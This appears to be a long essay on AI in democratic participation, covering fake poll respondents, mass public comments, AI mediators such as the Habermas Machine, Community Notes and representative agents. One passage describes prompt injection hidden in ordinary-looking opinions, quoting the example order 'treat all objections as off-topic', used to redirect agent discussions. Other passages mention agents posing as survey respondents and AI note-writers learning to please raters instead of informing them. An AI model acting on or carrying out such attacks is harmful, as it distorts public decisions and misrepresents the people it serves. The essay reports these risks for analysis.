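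Such a small number is enough because the polls were close. If 1,500 people split 51% to 49%, the leader is ahead by 30 respondents, and 31 fakes put the other candidate in front. If they split 60% to 40%, an operator would need 300 fakes to produce a tie. Chance could easily reverse the closer result too, since the margin of error on the lead in a poll of that size is about five points. But fakes are more dangerous than chance because they all push one way. Averaging ten polls cancels much of the random error, but it would preserve a bias planted in all ten.

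Westwood showed what an agent can do, but not how many agents are already in survey panels. The first people to use them widely may have no political aim, because an agent that costs five cents per survey and collects a dollar makes a profit. Its answers would reflect the tendencies of a language model, and a council could mistake them for the views of its residents.

Harder questions are unlikely to solve this for long, since each new model will answer them better. Controlling who enters the survey is more promising. If a pollster draws addresses at random and sends invitations by post, an operator cannot volunteer 50 invented people. A real recipient could still let an agent fill in the form, but that corrupts one response instead of 50. In-person interviews would be safer still. Both methods cost far more than an open online panel, so small councils may be the last to adopt them.

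### Remedies and what they cost real participants

An agency can ask some of the people named on comments whether they wrote them. This takes little effort, but it only works if people reply. To estimate the share of unauthorised comments to within ten percentage points, an agency needs about 96 answers. At the air district's response rate of 3%, it would have to contact about 3,300 people. A confirmation message sent on the day of the comment would probably get more replies than one sent months later, when people may have forgotten. Officials would have to treat non-replies as missing information, or they would discard genuine comments from people who overlooked the message.

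**Requiring identity.** The air district is considering a secure portal for comments, and in 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to require human verification of electronic comments, according to an O'Reilly article. Identity checks block invented people and make impersonation harder, but they also deter tenants who fear their landlord and employees who fear their boss. Californians may now comment at local meetings under an alias, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the Assembly committee that officials could not establish who is human without intruding on commenters' privacy. Personhood credentials could intrude less because they don't reveal who the person is, though a campaign could still recruit 20,000 real people to send its text.

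A narrower California law, signed on 30 September 2026, does not count an AI system as a "person" entitled to comment or request records, and it bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human took part (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own participation if its volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This exception protects a disabled resident who dictates a letter to an agent, but it is less clear whether it covers a reporter who uses AI to send the same records request to 400 agencies.

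The law's new ban also covers only deception that uses AI, so if CiviClick's denial is true, it would not have applied to the case that inspired the law. Agencies may check for AI with tools that developers must provide, but those tools look for marks that are required only in images, video and audio, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), so they may not help with emails. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) reports that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. This seems to me the worst option, because it would penalise people for needing help with their writing and let through any fraud that a human typed.

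**Inviting a random panel.** Officials can find out what the public thinks by asking a random sample of it. A campaign cannot buy places on the panel, and 1,000 people who answer honestly give an estimate accurate to within about three percentage points. But people outside the sample are not heard. In a city of 500,000 with 200 mobile plumbers, a panel of 1,000 would include fewer than one of them on average, although the road charge might ruin their trade. People who accept an invitation may also have more free time than those who decline.

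**Weighing arguments.** Officials can ignore how many comments take each side and look for reasons and facts they had not considered. Ten thousand copies of one argument then have the same weight as one copy, and a single plumber can change the policy by pointing out something officials missed. Schneier's *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* suggests that AI could help by finding the perspectives that make a comment distinctive. Agencies seem to be starting with something less useful. Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. If officials then add up the results, they are only automating a count that mass-produced messages have made unreliable. Lee also describes a legal risk, because agencies must give reasons for their decisions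 and nobody can generally explain how such AI systems reach theirs.

This approach favours people who can argue well. A pensioner who writes only that she can't afford the charge has told the council something important, but a company's lawyers will supply 30 pages of evidence. An agent could help her explain what the charge would do to her budget. It could also help a campaign produce hundreds of different, plausible objections, each of which officials must read and perhaps answer. Some British ombudsmen now limit the length of complaints, which seems fair if they also let people with complicated cases ask for more space.

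A council deciding on the road charge could measure support with a random sample and keep an open consultation to learn about effects it had missed, without publishing a total for the messages it receives. Campaigns would then have less reason to buy letters, and residents could still use an agent to write one. Anonymous comments would do little harm, because officials can check whether the charge would ruin the plumbers without knowing who raised the concern.

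## AI as mediator and fact-checker of public debate

Surveys and consultations collect residents' views on the road charge, but they don't get residents to respond to one another. A public meeting does, but it needs a good chair and reaches few people. An *AI mediator* is a system that helps participants find common ground without representing any of them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

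### How the Habermas Machine writes a joint statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine with more than 5,700 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. The participants never talk to each other. The machine works like a mediator who goes back and forth between people in separate rooms, and one question takes about 15 minutes:

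- **Opinions.** Each participant privately writes a short paragraph that gives a view and the reasons for it.
- **Candidate statements.** A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
- **Predicted rankings.** A second model, trained on the choices of earlier participants, predicts how each member of the group would rank the candidates.
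- **Aggregation.** A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements that participants see. They rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
- **Critique and revision.** Participants write down what they would change about the winner. The machine drafts and ranks a new set of statements, and the group votes again.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs. Suppose five residents are discussing the road charge, and the machine has drafted three statements.

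| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opponents | No charge | Charge with exemptions | Full charge |
| Two supporters | Full charge | Charge with exemptions | No charge |
| One undecided | Charge with exemptions | Full charge | No charge |

On first choices alone, "no charge" and "full charge" would tie with two votes each. In head-to-head comparisons, the charge with exemptions beats each of them three to two, so it wins. If no candidate beats all the others, the method compares the strength of chains of victories. It also prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

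Small mistakes can change the result. If the second model wrongly ranks the full charge first for the undecided resident, the full charge wins. It also wins if the first model never drafts a version with exemptions, because the undecided resident prefers a full charge to none. Participants can object in their critiques, but by then they are discussing a draft that most of them did not want.

The predictions therefore matter a great deal. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election did the most to raise people's endorsement of the result. They also found that their small model, trained on people's actual rankings, did better than a much larger general-purpose one. A city that asked a commercial chatbot to summarise everyone's views would be using a different and less tested method.

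### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Nobody has shown that the machine would beat an experienced professional. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

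Critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the first one in 64 to 68% of cases. They might have liked it simply because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the critiques. Groups ranked statements higher when the revisions used the critiques.

People's own views also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect equals one such switch in every five groups. Agreement did not change when participants only read and rated each other's opinions. But in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, it rose about as much as it did with the machine. The benefit may therefore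 come from having anyone draft a common text, in which case the machine's main advantage is that it can do so in seconds.

One fear is that a machine designed to find agreement will leave out minority views. Tessler and colleagues tested this by placing every text on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the question. The minority made up 29% of the average group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. This is good evidence that the statements do not simply reflect the majority's view, but weaker evidence that they include people's particular reasons. For example, if one opponent of the road charge worries about the cost and another about cameras that record every journey, a statement could fall halfway between support and opposition without mentioning the cameras.

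The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023 with 200 people chosen to match the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75% and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

Since language models can be very persuasive, such shifts might come from a slant in the statements rather than from the other participants. The team checked whether groups moved further when more of the statements leaned one way. The estimated effect was positive, but small enough that it could easily be chance. A modest steering effect remains possible, and most of the researchers worked for the company that built the system, so an independent test would be valuable.

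### Participation, quality and equality

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI mediation could ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A democratic process should include as many people as possible, give everyone equal influence and involve careful thought, but it is hard to do all three at once. A referendum is inclusive and equal, though many people vote without much thought. Online forums let anyone join a discussion, but the loudest or best organised can dominate. A citizens' assembly gives a balanced group time to think, but its cost keeps the group small.

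Current language models can take in a thousand opinions at once, but the experiments had groups of five, and their success may not carry over to larger groups. The easiest way to win the support of a thousand residents is to say very little, for instance that the city needs clean air and fair transport. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge the danger of such bland statements. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they compared ten ways of combining the opinions of agents that speak for absent users into one statement. According to two AI judges, no method was best at both reflecting the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on.

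People also can't check a summary of a thousand opinions for errors or for views that nobody expressed. The team's most promising remedy is to work in layers. The machine could divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten and find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level.

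Layers make errors easier to find, but they can filter out small minorities. Suppose ten of the residents are mobile plumbers and a statement includes only concerns raised by at least two of its ten sources. Most of the plumbers will be alone at their tables, so their tables' statements will leave out their concern. If two sit together, their table will probably be the only one in its cluster to mention the concern, so the cluster's statement will leave it out. The plumbers could at least see where this happened and complain, if the organisers had set up a way to do so.

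The Habermas Machine does not check facts. If most residents wrongly believe that a proposed charge will be £50 a day, the machine will help them agree on a statement based on that error. Citizens' assemblies deal with this problem by hearing from experts. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI could answer participants' questions from an agreed set of sources and coach people who struggle to express their views. They warn that one-to-one coaching also builds rapport, which could be used to manipulate people.

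Each participant gets one predicted ballot, but these predictions may be less accurate for some people than for others. Language models may do worse with non-standard English, so a resident who writes in dialect could have less influence than a lawyer without either of them knowing. The researchers propose letting people see and correct the predictions made about them. This seems essential for any real decision, because people otherwise can't tell whether the software counted their opinion correctly.

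People may also lie about their preferences. Suppose the two supporters in the earlier example write as though they hated exemptions even more than no charge. Their predicted ranking becomes full charge, no charge, exemptions. "No charge" now beats the exemptions by four to one, the exemptions beat the full charge by three to two, and the full charge beats "no charge" by three to two. Under the Schulze method, the compromise loses and the full charge ties with "no charge". The supporters now have a chance of getting their favourite, but they also risk getting no charge, the outcome they like least.

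Participants don't need to understand the voting rule to try something like this. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,947 simulated discussions in which agents for invented people divided up a budget. These people got a result closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write longer messages or cooperate less. Asking for exact figures also helped, and honest figures worked better than exaggerated ones. A single AI wrote the final budget in those discussions, whereas the Habermas Machine uses equal ballots, which should limit the advantage of long messages. A long paragraph could still influence which statements it drafts.

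### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics object to the system's aim as well as its possible errors. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation as Habermas understood it. On this reading, Habermas wanted people to give reasons and respond to them freely, even if they ended up disagreeing, and did not want discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

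The lack of contact between participants makes this criticism more serious. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the machine's process "a very controlled form of deliberation", and Blog@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. A resident who hears a plumber explain how he would lose his business may come to trust him, even if she still supports the charge. She is less likely to trust him after reading a paragraph that mentions "impacts on small businesses". But people may write more honestly when their neighbours can't judge them.

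Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean a single opinion. A group can endorse a statement of where its members agree and differ, then vote on the differences. Participants also said they usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressure to adopt a view, though they were research volunteers with nothing at stake. The objection would be stronger if a council treated a machine-written statement as a decision than if it used one as a draft for a meeting.

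### Polis and proportional representation of opinions

Other systems describe disagreement instead of trying to reduce it. On Polis, participants submit short statements about a policy and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, then reports which statements divide the groups and which win support across them. According to *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), governments in Taiwan and Australia have used Polis for national policymaking. The United Nations has used a similar system, Remesh, in its peacebuilding work.

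Polis makes it easy to trace a result back to the votes, which is harder with a text written by a language model. It also works with very large groups, but it only measures support for statements that somebody submitted. If no resident proposes an exemption for tradespeople, the results cannot show that most people would accept one.

Generative social choice combines a language model, which writes new statements, with a mathematical rule for representing the whole range of opinion in a short list, called a slate. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), each of the *k* statements on the slate represents *n/k* of the *n* people, rounded where necessary. The slate is unfair if at least *n/k* people would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates the statement that represents them below that level.

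With ten residents and five statements, each statement represents two people.

| View | Residents | Statements on a fair slate | Statements on an unfair slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Charge with exemptions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No charge | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On the unfair slate, the fourth statement for the full charge has to represent the two opponents, but both rate it very low and would give "no charge" the top rating. Two people out of ten are entitled to one of the five statements, so the slate breaks the rule.

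Requiring each statement to represent the same number of people also prevents a misleading impression of balance. Boehmer and colleagues point out that if nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one statement for each side would suggest an even split.

To build a fair slate, the process searches for the statement and group of *n/k* people that maximize the lowest rating anyone in the group gives the statement. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate always satisfies the rule if the language model finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly.

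In practice, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Boehmer and colleagues later proved a weaker version of the guarantee that allows for such errors. This version weakens gradually as the model becomes less accurate, so larger groups may be left out or end up with a worse statement.

Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion, where few people would endorse a common statement. They used the opinions of 100 Americans to produce five statements, then showed them to another 100. Of the second group, 84 said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Each participant had to recognise their view in only one of the five statements, so the result does not mean that they agreed with each other. It suggests that a short text can give a council an accurate picture of a deep disagreement.

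The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough. A city of 500,000 would need a slate of 2,500 statements to guarantee one to its 200 mobile plumbers. A longer slate protects smaller minorities but is harder to read, and whoever sets its length decides which groups are too small to be guaranteed a statement.

### Deliberation.io in Washington, D.C.

Even a well-run public deliberation achieves little if the government ignores the result. In 2025, according to the city's own account (OCTO, 2025), the technology office of Washington, D.C., announced a pilot of Deliberation.io, an online platform for AI-supported public discussion. The office planned to use it to collect residents' views around a public meeting on AI that July, and to make it more widely available if the pilot went well.

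More than 100 residents took part, according to OCTO's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), a set of slides from November. They wanted one simple way into all the city's services, plain language and protection for their data. OCTO promised to use these findings to guide its spending. According to the slides, the feedback also "validates" a $4.5 million investment in modernising the city's websites.

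That word suggests that residents confirmed an existing plan. The slides do not name any decision that the city changed, and almost any group of residents would ask for simpler services, as this one did. Residents also met in groups with human facilitators, so we cannot tell from the slides what the AI contributed. The office's next question for the platform was how much the government should support AI innovation, which is too broad for an answer to settle any specific issue.

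Public evidence that AI mediation has changed a government decision is therefore still lacking, at least in this case. A more informative pilot would ask about a choice that officials had not yet made, such as which drivers should be exempt from the road charge. The council would say in advance how it would use the result, and afterwards publish what it had changed or why it had refused. Without this commitment, a government can collect views until it finds support for what it already intended to do.

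### How Community Notes uses disagreement to check facts

On the social network X, users can write short notes that correct a post or add context to it. A note becomes visible to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Tessler and colleagues count this approach among the methods that have proved effective at identifying low-quality information.

The basic version of the rating model, which X has published, predicts the rating that one person gives to one note:

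predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean of all ratings. The rater effect, iᵤ, is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The last term is the product of two viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. It is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The software estimates these factors from patterns in the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. The note effect, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after the model accounts for their viewpoints. In the basic version, a note needs an effect of at least 0.40 to appear.

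Suppose the overall mean is 0.3 and raters belong to two camps, with viewpoint factors of 1 and −1. One note averages 0.7 from each camp. Its viewpoint factor is zero and its effect is 0.4, so X shows it. A second note averages 1.0 from the first camp and 0.2 from the second. Its viewpoint factor is 0.4 and its effect is only 0.3, so it stays hidden. It would stay hidden even if 80% of the raters came from the first camp, which would give it a higher simple average than the first note (0.84 against 0.70).

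The model is a partial defence against synthetic consensus because a thousand accounts that always take the same side add little to a note's effect. To promote a note, an operator would need accounts that had a record of disagreeing with each other and then agreed on that note. An AI swarm could try this, but building those records would take longer than sending a thousand likes.

The method's weakness is that agreement between opponents isn't the same as truth. An accurate note stays hidden if one camp rejects it, which is most likely on the subjects where people disagree most bitterly. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reported that no note gained enough support to appear on 91% of the posts with at least one proposed note.

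### Notes written by AI

AI could help more notes succeed. De and colleagues had a language model combine the existing notes on a post into many new versions. A second model, trained on past ratings, picked the version most likely to appeal to people with different viewpoints. Michiel Bakker worked on both this system and the Habermas Machine, which has a similar design. In an experiment on 100 posts, participants preferred the new note to the best existing one about three-quarters of the time.

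Since 2025, X has also accepted notes written by AI programs, though human raters still decide which ones appear. This arrangement is sensible because AI programs can search for sources on far more posts than volunteers can, and no single model decides what the public sees. But it relies on raters noticing errors. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants hardly noticed which of an AI's claims were false. Raters can open a note's links and have more time than someone in a chat, but they may not bother to check a well-written note. If AI programs submit thousands of notes a day, the time careful raters have will limit how many are properly checked.

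A program that learns from ratings may also learn to please raters instead of informing them. Suppose a post claims that the road charge has doubled traffic on side streets. A note giving the measured increase may annoy one camp, so a note saying that "traffic patterns are complex" could win more support while telling readers less. Mediators face the same problem of bland agreement. X could reduce the risk by having independent experts check a random sample of AI-written notes for accuracy and usefulness.

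### Asking Grok whether a claim is true

Instead of waiting for a Community Note, many users of X tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, and ask whether a post is true. Grok replies within moments, and other readers can see its answer. Users can therefore have posts checked that no professional fact-checker would ever examine.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied more than a million fact-checking requests made in 2025 to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity. The two chatbots often disagreed. On posts that professional fact-checkers had also examined, each chatbot matched the professionals' verdict only a little more than half the time, somewhat less often than the professionals matched one another. In an experiment, however, seeing the chatbots' answers made people's beliefs more accurate. Grok therefore seems to be better than no fact-check,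 though worse than a good human one.

A Community Note has to win over people with different views, whereas Grok's answer is the output of one model under one company's control. If a million people ask Grok about the same claim, they get largely the same opinion, and any error reaches them all. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. That change was so clumsy that users noticed it immediately, but a slight change in how Grok judged claims about one party would be much harder to spot.

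A safer design would treat a chatbot's answer, with its sources, as a proposed note for people of different views to rate. Rating would take time, so X might show the answer immediately, labeled as unreviewed.

### Agents that filter the news for one person

A personal agent could do this checking unprompted. It might read everything a resident would otherwise see about the road charge, remove duplicated or suspicious posts, check claims against official figures and present what remains. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that if citizens could easily compare what politicians say with the evidence and with what they said before, politicians would have more reason to avoid dubious claims. He cites a Brazilian project from 2016 whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them for others to examine.

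Rosie is an encouraging example because its task is narrow and anyone can check the results. An agent that chooses a user's news is harder to check, because the user cannot easily judge what she never saw. An agent that removes fake accounts may also remove real people who write similarly. An agent that aims to keep its user satisfied may gradually show her only what she agrees with.

This could happen quickly. Suppose the agent starts with equal numbers of articles for and against the charge, and the resident opens 60% of the articles she agrees with and 40% of the others. Each week, the agent adjusts the mix to match the proportions she opened. The ratio of agreeable to disagreeable articles then grows by half every week, and after five weeks 88% of the articles support her view, although she had only a mild preference and never asked for the change.

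People hear the news from colleagues, family and television as well as social media, which may be why research has largely not confirmed earlier fears about filter bubbles. A personal AI agent could have a stronger effect than a social media feed if it replaced most of those sources, or if it summarised articles instead of linking to them, because a summary can leave out the opposing argument from an article the reader believes she has read.

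The same technology can also expose readers to opposing views. A reader could tell her agent to judge articles by relevance and reliability rather than by how much she enjoys them, and always to include the best argument against her own view. In the example, reserving a third of the list for opposing articles would stop the drift at 67%. But the people who want such challenge are probably those who need it least, so the default setting matters more than the options. It would be unwise to let a government choose that default, because the news is often about the government.

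Page's hopeful scenario requires agents that work for each citizen, and competition that prevents their makers from slanting what people learn. A company that earns money from advertising or from keeping users engaged has reasons other than the citizen's interests to shape the list. Its influence would be hard to see because every user receives a different selection and no outsider can compare them all.

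Users can still do some checking themselves. The agent could keep a list of everything it removed and show the resident a few random items from it each week. If she finds sensible posts by real neighbours, the filter is too strict. If most of the items are arguments against her own position, the filter has been protecting her from disagreement rather than manipulation.

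## Agents that deliberate and decide on a citizen's behalf

A personal agent that reads the news about the road charge for a resident could also discuss the charge in her place. A *representative agent* states views, ranks options or bargains for a particular person who is absent. A mediator like the Habermas Machine still requires people to write down their opinions and vote, so it reaches only those who have the time. A representative agent could take part in hundreds of decisions for the resident, including many she never hears about.

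### From digital twins to language models

In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo proposes giving each citizen a "digital twin", software that predicts how she would vote on every bill before parliament. Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, had the idea in 2018. The citizen would train her twin by answering questionnaires and correcting its mistakes, and could also let it learn from what she reads and buys. She would keep this information in her own data store and choose the prediction software from an open marketplace, so no single company would control the system.

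Hidalgo notes that few people use direct democracy when they get the chance. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend €30 million, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, a long-running project that asks citizens about Senate bills gets only a few thousand votes per bill. He concludes that people lack the time and attention for more decisions, and that another voting website would not help. He proposes digital twins whose unofficial votes would be a starting point for debate, not a replacement for parliament.

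Language models have made such twins easier to build. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested them on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between policies in random pairs, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Six language models learned from some of these choices and predicted the rest. Their predictions were better than those made by assuming that left-wing people always pick Lula's policies and right-wing people always pick Bolsonaro's.

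That is a low bar, since many voters disagree with their own side about something. Gudiño-Rosero also found that adding the predictions to a random sample of the group's members improved estimates of what the whole group wanted. But those estimates can be accurate even when many of the individual predictions are wrong, and an agent acting for one citizen has to be right about that citizen.

### What makes an agent faithful

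Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, find that requiring a representative agent to write exactly what its principal would have written is both too strict and too lenient a test. It is too strict because the wording often doesn't affect the decision. A council might grant the same exemption whether a resident writes "I can't afford this" or her agent writes "the charge would hurt low earners". The test is also too lenient because small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion.

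They propose instead that an agent is faithful if it brings about the same collective outcome as the person would have. More exactly, the outcome should be worth the same to the participants on average. Their measure of an agent's failure is

gap = max L(E[Q(outcome with the person)], E[Q(outcome with the agent)]).

Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over chance, and L measures how far apart the two averages are. The maximum runs over a chosen set of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, because an agent might do well under one voting rule and badly under another. A perfectly faithful agent has a gap of zero.

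Jarrett and colleagues used 1,662 British discussions to test whether a model could stand in for a participant. In each discussion, people stated an opinion, read a machine-drafted joint statement and criticised it. The researchers trained two models to write the criticism instead. When the trained models replaced every participant, the revised statements were worth about as much to the participants as the originals, whereas untrained models made them clearly worse. One participant had accepted a wealth tax but warned that the rich would leave if it was too severe. The larger trained model reproduced that warning, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

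This is a limited success. People had already written their own opinions, so the agents only had to react to a draft. Another model estimated how much the participants valued each statement.

Under this definition, an agent could look faithful simply because it had no influence, as would happen if a mediator ignored its criticism completely. When the researchers replaced only one participant, an AI judge that compared the revised statements with the originals found little difference between the models, probably because the mediator ignores unusual criticisms. The choice of model still mattered, since untrained models lowered the estimated value of the result. Agents' mistakes can also cancel out. If 600 of 1,000 residents support the road charge, and their agents report 100 supporters as opponents and 100 opponents as supporters, the count is still 600 to 400 even though the agents have misrepresented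 one resident in five.

A city would therefore also have to ask residents whether their agents had stated their views correctly. Jarrett and colleagues agree that human endorsement is the most solid test. They built their agents to simulate discussions and say they are not proposing them as substitutes for human accountability.

### How Habermolt speaks for its users

Habermolt, a public website run by Low and colleagues, lets agents speak for real people who are absent. An agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file, called its memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, and writes a short opinion in the user's name.

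Agents can also propose a joint statement if they judge that an important position is missing. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner, as in the Habermas Machine. When a new statement arrives, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can move it up or down later.

The user can correct the memory, opinion or ranking at any time. Since she wasn't there when her agent spoke, the site sends her a weekly email about the recent action that an AI judge rates as most likely to have misrepresented her.

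By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each discussion were, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory alone and 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, although almost all of these agents had plenty of information about their users.

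One explanation is that an agent fills gaps in its memory with the language model's usual view of the topic. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747). But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to be interviewed about an issue may hold more unusual views on it. If the explanation is right, a thousand agents could express far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

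Of the 91 people whose agents submitted an opinion on the site, only eight ever revised one. Some users read their agent's work and approved it, but nobody knows how many, so the total number who checked is unknown. Still, if agents often misrepresent people, very few of those mistakes get fixed.

A correction may also do less than a user expects, because it usually updates only the agent's memory, which affects what the agent says in future. Opinions already submitted in similar discussions stay as they are until she finds and edits each one, which takes longer the more the agent has done for her. A council could avoid this problem by counting an agent's opinion only after the resident approves it. This would sacrifice some of the scale that makes agents attractive, but approving a paragraph takes a resident far less time than attending a meeting.

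### Which agents get their way

An agent can state its principal's views perfectly and still have less influence than a pushier agent. In the simulated budget discussions by Anthis and colleagues, agents gained influence by speaking later in each round, writing longer messages, or cooperating less. Influence also varied among models from five companies, with Claude Opus 5 having the most and Mistral Large the least.

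Each budget covered four priorities. The measure of influence is how similar the final budget was to the one the person wanted, which is 100 minus half the sum of the percentage-point differences for each priority. If a resident wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the group chooses 25% for each, the differences add up to 40 points and the similarity is 80.

Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of Google's Gemini models and reported the size of each effect. The first two rows below extend their estimates across the full range of instructions.

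| Change in the agent | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| States exact preferences in figures | 2.5 |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

These gains are small in absolute terms but large compared with the benefit of being represented at all. A person's preferred budget was only 6.2 points closer to the result of her own group than to the results of groups where she had no agent, and long messages alone produced a gain of more than half that. The advantage would go to people who know to tell their agents to write at length. If everyone did so, it would presumably disappear, and the discussions would only be longer.

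Organisers can remove some of these advantages. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets that limit how often each agent may talk, though nobody has tested them. A word limit and a rotating order of speakers would be more direct. Organisers could also ask everyone for figures in the opening interview.

Stopping agents from agreeing too easily is harder. When Anthis and colleagues asked agents to write policies in words instead of budgets, every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that a representative agent that consults other agents can drop a correct belief because the group holds a wrong one. A resident's agent might therefore give up her objection to the road charge under pressure she would have resisted.

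Dishonest participants can also use prompt injection, which means hiding an order to the AI, such as "treat all objections as off-topic", inside what looks like an ordinary opinion. Gudiño-Rosero warns that such attacks can amplify some views, suppress others or redirect a consensus. Agents that read one another's messages are exposed to these attacks in every exchange.

### What people think of being represented

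Anthis and colleagues also let 746 Americans try three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took part for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. When people compared the three on a scale from 1 to 10, they rated taking part themselves 7.6 on average, the representative agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

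The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person. That figure appears to come from a questionnaire people filled in after each process. In the direct comparison, agents closed only about half the gap. Agents did better on fairness. People rated them almost as fair as taking part themselves, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

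None of these processes involved other human participants. Asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to sending an agent. This shows less enthusiasm for public meetings than defenders of deliberation might hope for, but the participants were online survey-takers who had just used the agents and had not tried the human discussion.

Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents were happier about being represented. An organiser who tries to please each resident would therefore build agents that are worse for the group. People seem aware of the danger, since 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation of the process.

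### When some people have better agents

Word limits can't make a weak agent argue as well as a strong one. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. It argues that agents could create a new kind of inequality, because they act for people at scale and compete directly with one another. A resident with a slow internet connection can still make her own case at a meeting, but if she sends a weak agent to negotiate with a property developer's strong one, her case depends on how well that agent argues.

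A rule of one agent per person wouldn't solve this either. The developer could use a hundred other agents beforehand to search planning records and rehearse the negotiation, then send the one with the best arguments. But Sharp and colleagues note that extra agents add less when they are very similar, and that several modest agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent. A residents' group with little money might therefore get much of the benefit.

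Agents should also be compared with politics as it is now, where developers have lawyers and consultants while most residents have nobody to represent them. Lazar and Cuéllar want people to have *agent advocates*, which would serve only their principal's interests, as a personal lawyer does. Advocates could help individuals in court, but Lazar and Cuéllar think they would be most effective for groups. A tenants' association without staff could use one to follow every planning consultation, ask members what they think and form coalitions with other people's agents. A group's agent may also be easier to supervise than an individual's, because many members can notice if it gets their position wrong.

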